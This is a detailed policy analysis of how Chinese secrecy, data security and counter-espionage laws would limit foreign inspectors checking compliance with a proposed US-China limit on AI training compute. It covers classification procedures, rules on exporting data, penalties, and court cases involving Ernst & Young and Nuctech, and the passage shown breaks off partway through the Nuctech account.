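# Chinese secrecy, data security and counter-espionage laws as barriers to foreign AI inspectors

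## What would foreign AI inspectors in China need to see, and which laws apply?

China's State Secrets Law, Data Security Law and Counter-Espionage Law control who may see sensitive information there, who may send it abroad, and how the authorities treat people who obtain it without permission. These laws would apply to any foreign official who visited a Chinese data center to check that its operator was complying with an international limit on artificial intelligence. The official would also be subject to the rules on important data, meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public interest.

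No agreement provides for foreign inspectors to visit AI facilities in China. The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither government has announced that it will admit the other's officials to an AI facility. If a future agreement let a foreign government or an international body send inspectors to check compliance at Chinese sites, what they could lawfully do there would depend on what they needed to see.

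### Chips, weights and logs

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. Developers produce them through training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the model does well at predicting text or solving problems. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter it. A trillion weights take up one or two terabytes, so an inspector could carry out a copy on a portable drive. An agreement might still require some access to a model, because testing it is the most direct way to learn whether it can do something dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack.

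Training requires AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a standard number format. Developers of the largest models run thousands of such chips together for weeks or months in data centers, buildings full of servers with heavy power supplies and cooling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its verification scheme on the fact that these chips are expensive and specialized, and that frontier work takes thousands of them. An inspector can count the chips at a site and compare them with a chip inventory, which lists them by type, number and serial number.

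A chip count shows only a site's capacity, so an inspector would also want the compute log, which records which chips ran which jobs, when and for how long. Suppose an inventory lists 10,000 H100s, and the log shows that they spent thirty days on one training job at half their top speed. Multiplying chips by speed by time gives about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the agreement capped training at 10<sup>24</sup>, the job would have used about thirteen times the limit, and the inspector could work this out without seeing the model's weights. But an operator could falsify the log or leave chips off the inventory, and most of the more intrusive parts of an inspection are attempts to detect this.

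Inventories and logs also contain information unrelated to AI safety. A log may identify a data center's customers. An inventory of a Chinese site would show how many restricted American chips had reached it and how far domestic chips had replaced them. Chip exports are a current issue between the two governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named Nvidia's second-tier H200 as the most advanced chip that China may buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and Washington tightened its chip restrictions in the same week. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American inspector's chip count would end up with the US export-control office.

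### A demanding regime on paper

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their November 2025 draft sets out what a strict agreement between the United States and China would involve. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train by their figures, so the ban would have covered it.

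Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility. This threshold was apparently chosen because sixteen H100s, which perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second at full speed, would need two years to reach the banned total, and longer in practice, since no real cluster runs at full speed. The threshold is still low. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, and three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Inspectors would therefore need to inspect a few giant sites and a great many modest ones, presumably including universities and mid-sized companies.

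The chip limit might also have to fall over time to give the same assurance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of sixteen chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as hardware, although research is harder to inspect. They would verify the research restriction partly by interviewing researchers. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would also check that the developer had used only techniques on an approved list. To do that, they would probably have to look closely at how the developer trains its models, which companies guard almost as carefully as the weights.

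Scher and colleagues do not think that voluntary declarations would be enough to locate the chips, since each side would assume that the other was hiding some. They would combine supply-chain records, intelligence, whistleblowers and data on power consumption with challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another state suspects. These inspections are the hardest case for Chinese secrecy law. A declared commercial data center can be prepared for a visit, but a suspected site may belong to the army or a security agency. The suspicion may also be wrong, in which case the inspectors would have seen military secrets and found no violation.

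Under the draft, challenge inspections (surprise visits) would need approval from an Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China. The council's proactive decisions require consensus, so, read literally, the draft lets China veto challenge inspections on its own territory, and the United States do the same. Even if Chinese diplomats approved an inspection in the council, that would not be the same as clearance under Chinese law.

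Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips at monitored sites. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips could later reduce the number of visits, but they regard remote checks as immature and note that a chip's owner could decline to install the necessary software. They list the leaking of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. They also describe a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. A mild first stage might need little more than inventories and logs, and it would face far fewer obstacles in Chinese law than the full regime.

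### What inspectors would do, and the laws they would meet

Inspectors would choose from the same few physical activities whether the inspection regime is strict or mild. The table below lists each activity with the main Chinese laws that apply to it and the bodies that enforce those laws.

| Act | Purpose | Laws chiefly touched | Enforcing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a site | See that it exists and what it is for | State Secrets Law; Counter-Espionage Law | Secrecy administration; MSS |
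| Counting chips | Test the inventory | State Secrets Law; Data Security Law | Secrecy administration; CAC |
| Copying compute logs | Work out how much training took place | Data Security Law and important-data rules; Personal Information Protection Law if the logs identify people | CAC |
| Interviewing staff | Learn of work that the logs omit | State Secrets Law; Counter-Espionage Law | Secrecy administration; MSS |
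| Installing instruments | Watch power, network traffic or chip use between visits | Counter-Espionage Law; Cybersecurity Law | MSS; CAC and the police |
| Testing a model | Measure what it can do | Data Security Law; State Secrets Law if the model is for government use | CAC; secrecy administration |
| Taking records home | Analyze them and report | All three main laws, and the important-data rules | CAC; secrecy administration; MSS |

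The secrecy administration is the network of national and provincial offices that oversee classification and settle disputes over it. A state secret is a matter bearing on national security and interests that an authority has classified by legal procedure, so that only certain people may know it for a set time. Officials must also protect work secrets, which are sensitive government information that does not qualify as a state secret. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main data regulator, but the police and the ministries in charge of particular industries also regulate data. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) enforces the Counter-Espionage Law. Inspectors and their governments would worry about the MSS most, because it is both China's civilian intelligence service and a police force with powers of detention.

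The data laws mainly affect the Chinese company, which could face penalties for handing over a log. The Counter-Espionage Law can apply to the inspector who receives the log and the engineer who explains it, even in casual conversation. An inspection could therefore fail after the inspectors are let in, because staff think it safer not to answer their questions.

Taking records out of China involves more of these laws than any other part of an inspection. Negotiators could partly avoid this problem by having inspectors analyze the records on site and leave with only a conclusion. Arms-control practitioners use the term "managed access" for inspections under rules that let the host shield sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. How much any such arrangement would help depends on what the laws say and how much discretion they give officials.

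### Where the diplomacy stands

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Shortly before the Washington visit, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. A chip inventory would reopen the dispute over those controls.

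After the summit the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. It did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both arrangements in a one-page statement with few details, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, said the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments had agreed only to talk, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, did not want them to go further. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026). Resistance to inspectors would come from the American side as well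 as from Beijing, since any regime that China could accept would presumably send Chinese officials into American data centers too.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but it is not clear that it took place. Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that on November 10 Secretary of State Marco Rubio mentioned technical-level conversations with the Chinese but had nothing to announce, and called the matter "a work in progress". A week later neither government had named a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 24 Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as planned for that month.

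Neither side included inspection among the topics it previewed before the talks. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a piece from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, listed three: a shared grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in the wider discussion. Bessent's list, as reported by EconoTimes, included checks on advanced systems before release. This is the closest either list comes to inspection, but nothing in his reported remarks suggests that foreign officials would do the checking. The Yuyuan Tantian piece also raised the question of what should happen if a government failed to report an incident. Negotiators who pursued that question would soon have to discuss how the other side would detect the unreported incident.

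According to Bessent, as reported by AsiaOne, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. His account includes no way to check that either army complies. The leaders were further apart on civilian AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against regulation, which he thought might slow innovation, while Xi wanted people to keep control of the technology. They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

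On December 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that countries should act if they could build a global, verifiable pause in AI development that included China. The spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that China supports exchanges on AI safety at the United Nations and a governance framework with broad consensus, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026). She neither accepted the idea nor ruled it out, and she did not mention verification.

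## How does information become a state secret, and can a foreigner be shown it?

Before showing a compute log to a foreign inspector, a Chinese data center's managers would need to know whether the log contained a state secret. The governing statute is the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), usually called the State Secrets Law. China's legislature passed it in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and February 2024. Lawmakers approved the 2024 revision after two readings instead of the usual three, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The revision took effect that May, and the Japanese trade agency JETRO still listed it as the latest version in March 2026.

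### How an authority creates a secret

Under Article 2, information is a state secret only if it has been classified by legal procedure. By that definition alone, an unclassified document would fall outside the law however sensitive it was, but later articles make this less reassuring for an inspector.

Article 13 lists the fields in which authorities must classify a matter if a leak could harm the country's security or interests. These fields are major policy decisions, defense, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, and security work and criminal investigation, plus any others the national secrecy administration adds. A large AI project could plausibly come under several of them. But the article is close to circular, because its entry for science and technology covers "secrets" in that field and gives no test for telling them from ordinary research.

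Catalogs known as "scopes of secrets" set out in detail what counts as a state secret. The national secrecy administration writes them, alone or with the ministry concerned, and the Central Military Commission writes the military ones. The State Council's implementing regulations, in force since September 2024, require each catalog to name specific items and give their secrecy level, duration and permitted readers. The authorities have to publish a catalog only "within a relevant range", so a foreign government negotiating an inspection may be unable to read the list that determines what its inspectors can see.

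The foreign affairs category of state secrets includes secrets that China has promised another country it will keep. If an AI agreement required both sides to keep inspection findings confidential, the findings might become Chinese state secrets.

Articles 14, 17 and 20 set the level of a secret, who may assign that level and how long it normally lasts.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Normal maximum | Who may assign it |
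|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and bodies they authorize |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus city-level bodies and those they authorize |
| Confidential | Some harm | 10 years | As for "secret" |

Police and state security bodies can also classify matters within their own work. An authority that delegates its classification power must do so in writing, and the recipient cannot pass it on. A private AI company can therefore classify information only if an authority has delegated that power to it.

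A training log would be only of historical interest by the time even a ten-year classification lapsed, and the classifying body can extend the period before it ends. That body or its superior can also declassify information early if disclosure would no longer be harmful, and official publication ends secrecy at once. Early declassification may be the simplest solution for an AI agreement. If Chinese agencies declared that chip counts at commercial sites were not secret, operators would not need secrecy approval for each visit, though the data laws would still apply.

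Some commentators think foreigners exaggerate the law's reach. Geotechnopolit argued in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that most of the 2024 changes update or clarify the text and that the law is mainly about the duties of officials. The revision requires the catalogs to be necessary and reasonable. It also lets classifiers mark the exact "secret points" in a document, so one sensitive sentence need not make the whole file secret. The implementing regulations say classifiers should mark these points wherever they can identify them. An operator could then black out the marked lines of a log and show an inspector the rest.

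### Doubtful items and combined data

If a body produces something that seems to need classification but lacks the authority to classify it, Article 17 requires the body to protect the item first and immediately refer it to its superior. A body with no superior refers the item to the ministry or department in charge of its field, or to the secrecy administration. Under Article 25, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides unclear and disputed cases.

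The implementing regulations add a timetable for items that meet the law's general test but are not listed in any catalog. The body must give the item a provisional secrecy level, protect it at that level and report it within ten working days. The secrecy administration then has ten working days to decide.

Suppose an inspector asks for a month's log from a data center that rents some of its chips to a ministry. The managers notice jobs that might reveal what the ministry is doing. They cannot declare the log harmless themselves, so they withhold it and ask the secrecy administration for a ruling. If both take all the time they are allowed, the ruling comes after twenty working days, about four weeks. A routine inspection could still work if the managers sought the ruling well before the visit, but a challenge inspection, which depends on short notice, probably could not.

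Disputes over items that an authority has already classified can take longer. A body that disagrees with a classification must first object to whoever made it, then apply to the secrecy administration, in some cases at the provincial level and then the national level. The regulations set no deadline for these decisions, and until a decision is made, everyone must apply the highest classification level that any party has claimed. Only state bodies and entities that handle secrets can object, so an inspector has no standing. Neither the law nor the regulations provide for an appeal to a court.

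A purely commercial data center may not have to follow the referral procedure. The duty falls on state bodies and "institutions involving state secrets", which would include a company with a classified defense contract but perhaps not one that sells computing power to online retailers. However, Article 5 obliges every enterprise and citizen to guard state secrets, so a manager with any doubt would be wise to ask the provincial secrecy office, whatever the company's formal status.

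Officials also have reasons to answer cautiously. Article 58 makes them liable for classifying too much or too little, but only if serious consequences follow. A leak to a foreign government is much more likely to count as serious than an unnecessary classification. Officials' annual appraisals must cover their secrecy work. Henan province's secrecy rules, in force since February 2026, repeat this requirement and oblige even townships to appoint someone to manage secrecy day to day.

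Article 36 deals with data that becomes secret only in combination. Secrecy offices must guard against leaks from gathering or linking separate pieces of data, and the body holding the combined data must protect it as a state secret if it qualifies as one. The article gives no threshold. One site's chip count might be harmless, but the counts for every large site in China would show the country's total computing capacity. Compiling such totals is an inspectorate's job, so a series of lawful visits could produce a state secret even if no single visit revealed one.

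### The route for showing a secret to a foreigner

Chinese law has always allowed some disclosure of state secrets to foreigners. Under Article 30 of the 2010 law, a Chinese body could share secrets when it needed to do so in foreign exchanges and cooperation, or when its foreign employees needed them for their work. In both cases it had to get approval from the competent department of the State Council (China's cabinet) or of a provincial government, and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient.

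A side-by-side text of the two laws by NPC Observer, a website that tracks Chinese legislation, shows that the 2024 revision moved this rule to Article 37 and removed most of its content. The article now extends to foreign organizations set up inside China, but its only procedural requirement is that the Chinese body act "in accordance with relevant state provisions". The revision dropped the references to ministerial or provincial approval and to a confidentiality agreement.

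Article 44 of the implementing regulations restores part of the procedure. A body that wants to give a secret to a foreign party must follow state secrecy rules, review and assess the disclosure, sign a confidentiality agreement and ensure that the recipient meets the secrecy requirements. The article does not name an approving authority, set a deadline or give grounds for approval or refusal. In practice, a Chinese body would still need approval, because it would have to find and follow the rules for its own field.

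In surveying, for example, Chinese bodies can apply to share secret maps or measurements under the measures on providing classified survey results to foreign parties. If the central government approved the joint project, the Ministry of Natural Resources decides on the request. If a provincial or lower government approved it, the provincial natural resources department normally decides. Either must consult the military first. The Chinese partner submits the application and must show that the project needs the data, that the purpose is lawful, and that the type, quantity and precision of the data match the purpose.

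A similar rule for AI inspections could name an approving ministry and list the records inspectors may see. The requirement to match precision to purpose would suit an arrangement that gave inspectors totals rather than raw logs. The compulsory consultation would probably carry over too, giving the army a say in what foreigners could see at a civilian data center.

Approval to see a secret does not include permission to take it away. People may read classified documents only in places that meet secrecy standards, and they may not store secrets on unclassified equipment, which would presumably rule out an inspector's own laptop. Nobody may mail or ship a document or drive containing a secret out of the country. Carrying one across the border requires separate approval, and the regulations forbid it for top-secret material unless the state has made a specific exception.

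Moving interviews abroad would not avoid the problem, because Article 45 requires staff with access to secrets to get permission before leaving China, and the authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security. Companies that do classified work must use Chinese nationals for it unless the state provides otherwise, so a foreign technician could not easily join a verification team inside such a company.

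### Closed sites and work secrets

Some sites are themselves state secrets. Article 40 covers military restricted zones, military administrative zones and other places that are state secrets and closed to outsiders. Nobody may open such a place, or open more of it, without approval from "relevant departments", which the article does not name. The new version adds military administrative zones to the 2010 text and requires tighter secrecy in the area around classified military facilities and other important classified organizations. An inspector could therefore break secrecy rules by viewing a suspected site from next door, and the manager of a commercial building on a military compound could not let anyone in on the company's decision alone.

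Article 64 covers work secrets, meaning information that a state body or secret-handling institution produces or obtains while performing its functions and whose leak would cause "certain adverse effects". The article leaves the details to separate measures, which do not seem to have been issued. In the meantime, the implementing regulations require central agencies to define the work secrets in their own fields and file the lists with the national secrecy administration.

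Geotechnopolit compared work secrets with "controlled unclassified information" in the United States and pointed out that China's civil servants have had to protect them since a 2005 law. The category may also restrict private companies, although this account suggests they have little to fear from it. Under a consultation draft on companies listing overseas, a company would need approval from the competent authority before giving a foreign regulator documents containing state secrets or official work secrets. In doubtful cases, the secrecy administration would decide what was a state secret, and the department in charge of the field would decide what was a work secret. A data center that held a ministry's correspondence about computing quotas could face the same problem with a foreign inspector.

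Companies' trade secrets are separate from state secrets. Regulations that took effect in June 2026 explicitly extend trade-secret protection to data and algorithms, as Cheng reported in *New Chinese trade secret regulations take effect* (2026). A company can choose to share its own trade secrets with an inspector under a confidentiality agreement, but it has no such choice with state secrets.

### Penalties for passing secrets abroad

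The State Secrets Law provides for disciplinary action and the confiscation of illegal gains, and under Article 62, violations that amount to crimes go to the criminal courts. The main offense is in Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, which covers anyone who steals, spies out, buys or unlawfully provides state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organization or person. The normal sentence is five to ten years in prison, with up to five years or a lighter penalty in minor cases and ten years to life in especially serious ones. Article 113 allows the death penalty if the harm to the country is especially grave. The ordinary offense of leaking a state secret, in Article 398, carries at most seven years.

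These provisions could apply to a company engineer as well as to an inspector. The offense lies in providing a secret "unlawfully", so an engineer would want written clearance before handing over a log. The Supreme People's Court held in 2001 that Article 111 can apply even to material not marked as secret, if the person knew, or should have known, that it bore on national security and interests. The separate espionage offenses add to the risk for inspectors.

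Carelessness can also count as a leak. Under the secrecy administration's 2018 rules on leak cases, a secret counts as leaked if it has gone beyond the people allowed access to it and nobody can prove that unauthorized people did not learn it. If an escort left an inspector alone beside an open classified file, the company might have to prove that the inspector had not read it.

### A secrecy claim in court

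Courts seldom test a claim that Chinese secrecy law prevents disclosure to a regulator. A Hong Kong court did so in a dispute between the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), the city's market regulator, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY). EY's Hong Kong office had been auditing Standard Water, a mainland company that applied in November 2009 to list its shares in Hong Kong. The office resigned in March 2010 after finding inconsistencies in the company's documents, and Standard Water withdrew its application days later. The SFC wanted the audit papers to find out whether there had been false accounting.

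EY's mainland affiliate, Hua Ming, had done the fieldwork and kept the papers in Beijing. EY argued that it had no right to demand them and that mainland law barred auditors from handing such papers directly to an overseas regulator. It made the same objection to releasing hard drives already in Hong Kong. It also argued that the SFC should have gone through its mainland counterpart, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). According to Clifford Chance's *Hong Kong Court orders Ernst and Young to hand over auditing records* (2014), the SFC had already tried this, but the CSRC could not get the papers because Hua Ming disputed its jurisdiction.

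EY relied on 2009 mainland rules on secrecy in overseas listings, which required a company to get approval before giving state secrets to a foreign regulator and left doubtful cases to the secrecy administration. The two sides' experts on mainland law agreed that the rules did not ban all transfers and that whether an audit paper was secret depended on its contents. Neither expert had seen the papers, and EY offered no evidence that anyone suspected they contained secrets. The experts disagreed about which authorities had to give approval (Charltons, *Ernst & Young Discontinues Appeal over Producing Chinese Audit Working Papers*, 2015).

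In May 2014 the court ordered EY to produce the records. The judge dismissed the state-secrets argument as "a complete red herring", according to the Securities and Futures Commission's *Court orders EY to produce accounting records to SFC* (2014). He found that Hua Ming had acted as EY's agent, so EY could demand the papers from it. He also found that EY had deliberately withheld information. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills, writing for Conventus Law (2015), advised clients that a bare assertion of state secrecy would no longer be enough and that anyone claiming it had to seek approval from the mainland authorities.

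EY appealed but dropped the case in July 2015, after it had produced everything the SFC wanted, so no higher court ruled on the secrecy point. The SFC thanked the CSRC for its assistance, and Charltons reported that this led some observers to suspect the CSRC had helped to release the papers. The order may therefore have worked partly because mainland officials were willing to cooperate. New mainland rules that also took effect in July 2015 directed foreign regulators to seek audit papers through agreements with their Chinese counterparts, the route EY had recommended.

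Negotiators can take a useful principle from the judgment, that a company claiming secrecy should have to identify the secret and ask for clearance. The judgment would be much less practical help to an inspector in mainland China. The SFC was dealing with a Hong Kong firm under a Hong Kong court's jurisdiction, and EY never produced a ruling from the secrecy administration. An operator in Beijing or Inner Mongolia could ask for such a ruling, and no court outside the mainland could overturn it.

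The outcome might now be different even in Hong Kong. Under Article 47 of the national security law that Beijing imposed on the city in 2020, a court must ask the city's chief executive, whose answer is binding, to certify whether evidence involves state secrets when that question arises in a case.

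## What may a Chinese company not hand to a foreign official under the data laws?

A Chinese company may need permission to give a foreign official a compute log even if the log contains no state secrets, because it still counts as data. The main statute is the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in force since September 2021. It defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so it covers a paper chip inventory as well as a server log. The State Secrets Law also applies to data involving state secrets, and the Central Military Commission writes separate rules for military data.

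The law restricts what a company can give foreign inspectors in two ways. Important data needs official clearance before it leaves China, whoever receives it. Article 36 also bars companies from giving any data stored in China, however trivial, to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval.

### Ordinary, important and core data

Article 21 ranks data by its economic and social importance and by the harm that a leak or misuse would cause. A national coordinating body oversees a catalog of important data, and ministries and regions draw up their own more detailed catalogs. Core data, the most protected class, covers national security, the "lifelines" of the economy, important aspects of people's lives and major public interests. The law calls for stricter management of core data but does not specify what that involves. Data that is neither core nor important is classed as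 ordinary.

These definitions are so broad that an operator could not classify a compute log from the statute alone. The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, narrow the definition of important data to data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Because scale counts, a collection of records could be important data even if no single record was. Whether AI records meet the test depends largely on the catalogs.

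### Clearing important data for export

Under Article 31, operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and telecoms networks, follow the Cybersecurity Law when they send important data abroad. Everyone else follows rules that the CAC writes with other departments. In practice both groups need a CAC security assessment.

Under the CAC's 2022 measures, the company first assesses the risks itself and drafts a legal agreement with the foreign recipient. It then applies through the provincial cyberspace office, which has five working days to check that the file is complete. The national CAC has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application and another 45 to assess it, with extensions for complicated cases. Even without extensions, that makes 57 working days, or more than eleven weeks, which is too long for any challenge inspection to wait for records.

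The assessors look at whether the transfer is necessary, how sensitive the data is and what the laws of the recipient's country would allow. A foreign government would be an awkward recipient because its agreement with the Chinese company would have to limit how it used and shared the data. The CAC would probably ask whether an American inspectorate could share chip counts with the export-control office.

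Routine reporting would be easier to clear. Under the CAC's March 2024 rules on cross-border data flows, an approval lasts three years and the company can apply to extend it. One approval might therefore cover monthly reports in a fixed format, but a change in their purpose or content would require a new application.

The 2024 rules also removed much of the guesswork for companies. A company need not apply to have its data assessed as important data if no department or region has told it that the data is important or published a notice saying so. The Network Data Security Management Regulations repeat this rule but still require companies to identify and report their important data. Free-trade zones may also publish lists of the data that needs clearance, and data not on a zone's list can be exported without it. A data center in such a zone could have a much simpler export procedure than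 one elsewhere.

Under the 2025 regulations, companies that hold important data must also assess the risks before providing it to anyone else, even if the data stays in China, unless they are performing a statutory duty or obligation. A domestic law that required operators to show records to inspectors might exempt them from this assessment.

### Article 36 and foreign officials

Clearance from the CAC would not by itself satisfy Article 36. The article has no exemption for ordinary data and covers a spreadsheet of cooling costs as well as a training log. It does not cover data stored outside China, so a Chinese developer that rented chips in Malaysia and kept the logs there could share them without approval under this article.

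The first sentence of Article 36 directs the competent Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under the relevant laws and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The ban is in the second sentence, which makes no exception for treaties. On the most natural reading, a treaty can establish how a request reaches the Chinese authorities, but the transfer still needs approval. One could argue that China gives its approval in advance by signing a treaty that requires the transfer, but a company's lawyers would probably not rely on that argument without something in writing.

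Article 36 does not name the competent authority or set a deadline. An AI agreement could fill both gaps by naming a ministry and requiring it to issue a standing approval for listed records. The force of treaties in Chinese law would determine how far this commitment binds officials.

It is also unclear whether an AI inspectorate would be a "judicial or law enforcement" body, which the law does not define. The US Commerce Department's export-control office would almost certainly qualify. An international agency with no power to punish anyone is a harder case, and the English translations differ. The National People's Congress's version bars giving data to any such "overseas" body. *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, refers to institutions "of foreign countries". This is closer to the Chinese text, which uses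 the ordinary term for a foreign country. An agency that belonged to many states, including China, could argue that it was not an institution of any foreign country.

Chinese practice gives that argument little support. The European Commission belongs to a union of states, yet the security-equipment maker Nuctech invoked Article 36 against it, and the Chinese government later backed the company. But the Commission can fine companies, and China is not a member of the EU. An inspectorate that China had helped set up, and that only reported its findings to governments, would have a better claim to fall outside the article. A sentence in an agreement could settle whether the article applies to such an inspectorate.

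The ban binds organizations and individuals in China, while the authorities grant approval. A Chinese ministry could therefore collect the records and pass them to the inspectors itself. But under Article 38, state bodies may collect data only as their statutory duties require and must keep trade secrets confidential, so the ministry would need a legal basis both for collecting the records and for passing them on. The inspectors would also want to check that nobody had altered the records on the way, perhaps by comparing a sample with the machines on site.

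### Reading a screen, reading from abroad and taking notes home

The Data Security Law does not define "provide", so it is unclear whether an operator provides data by letting an inspector read it on a screen. It may well, because the law lists disclosure among the forms of data processing, and Article 36 would achieve little if a foreign investigator could sit in a company's office and read its files. One could argue that the operator provides nothing if the inspector leaves without a copy, but a cautious operator would still ask for approval.

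In its guide for companies applying for an export assessment, the CAC treats data on a server in China as exported if an organization or person abroad can query, retrieve or download it. If chip-use records were important data, a live display of them in an inspectorate's office in Vienna would need clearance even if nobody there saved a file. The guide does not settle whether it would also count as an export if a foreign official read the same display inside the Chinese data center.

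An inspector who copied important data into a notebook and flew home with it would probably be exporting that data, because a notebook is a record of information. A bare finding, such as "no training run exceeded the limit", would be the safest thing to carry, because the inspector wrote it and the operator never stored it. That argument weakens as the finding becomes more detailed. Exact chip numbers, for example, would look much like the operator's own inventory.

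The law can also apply after the inspectors return home, because Article 2 makes people liable for processing data outside China in a way that harms China's national security or public interests. Within China, Articles 32 and 51 forbid anyone to obtain data by theft or other illegal means and provide for punishment under other laws. An inspector who photographed a screen without permission could therefore be personally liable.

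### Fines for the company and its staff

Most of the penalties in the Data Security Law would fall on the company that hands over the data and the people responsible. The amounts below are in yuan, which traded at about 6.8 to the dollar in April 2026.

| Violation | Fine on the company | Fine in serious cases | Fine on each person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending important data abroad in breach of the export rules | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 million | 10,000 to 100,000; in serious cases 100,000 to 1 million |
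| Giving data to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 5 million | 10,000 to 100,000; in serious cases 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Breaking the core-data rules and endangering national sovereignty, security or development interests | 2 million to 10 million | No separate scale | None specified |

The highest fine for an unapproved handover to a foreign authority is 5 million yuan (about $735,000, or roughly the price of two dozen H100 chips in 2025), which a large AI company could afford. In serious cases, the authorities can also suspend the company's business or revoke its license, which would be much worse for it. The personal fines matter too, since an engineer who opens a file for an inspector might be risking more than a year's pay. Core-data violations can also lead to prosecution.

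### Related laws on personal data, evidence and networks

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which parallels Article 36 of the Data Security Law, bars companies from giving personal information stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval. A compute log would contain such information if it named the engineers who started each job. In serious cases the maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, at least ten times the limit for an unapproved handover under the Data Security Law. Operators could largely avoid the problem by removing the names, because the law doesn't cover properly anonymized information.

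China's 2018 law on international judicial assistance in criminal matters forbids anyone in the country from providing evidence or assistance for foreign criminal proceedings without official consent. An ordinary compliance check is not a criminal proceeding, but the serial numbers in a chip inventory could help American prosecutors trace smuggled chips, and Chinese officials might then see the inspectors as collecting evidence. A clause barring the use of inspection records in criminal cases would reduce that risk.

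The Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025, mainly affects how operators protect their networks. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes a new article supporting AI research, computing infrastructure and the monitoring of AI risks, but the article does not provide for foreign inspection. Article 29 forbids people to intrude into networks, steal network data or supply tools for doing so, which is one reason inspectors would need clear written permission before attaching an instrument to a server.

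Article 23 would also help inspectors, because it requires network operators to record the state of their networks and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. These logs are not necessarily compute logs, but inspectors could compare the two. Heavy traffic between thousands of servers would need an explanation if the compute log showed no large job that week.

A chip inventory also describes a supply chain, so negotiators would have to check it against the State Council's 2026 regulations on supply-chain security (Decree 834). In particular, they would have to find out whether the regulations limit information gathering by foreigners.

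### Nuctech's refusal to hand over mailboxes

The EU courts have considered whether these laws excuse a company from answering a foreign authority. The case concerns Nuctech, a Chinese state-owned maker of X-ray scanners, and the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the European Commission investigate whether foreign government money distorts competition in Europe.

In April 2024 European Commission officials made an unannounced four-day inspection of Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands. They asked for the mailboxes of several employees who were Chinese citizens. Nuctech's European subsidiaries replied that their parent company kept the messages on servers in China. The Commission told them to preserve the mailboxes and then to produce them by May 27. On May 29 the subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it in the meantime.

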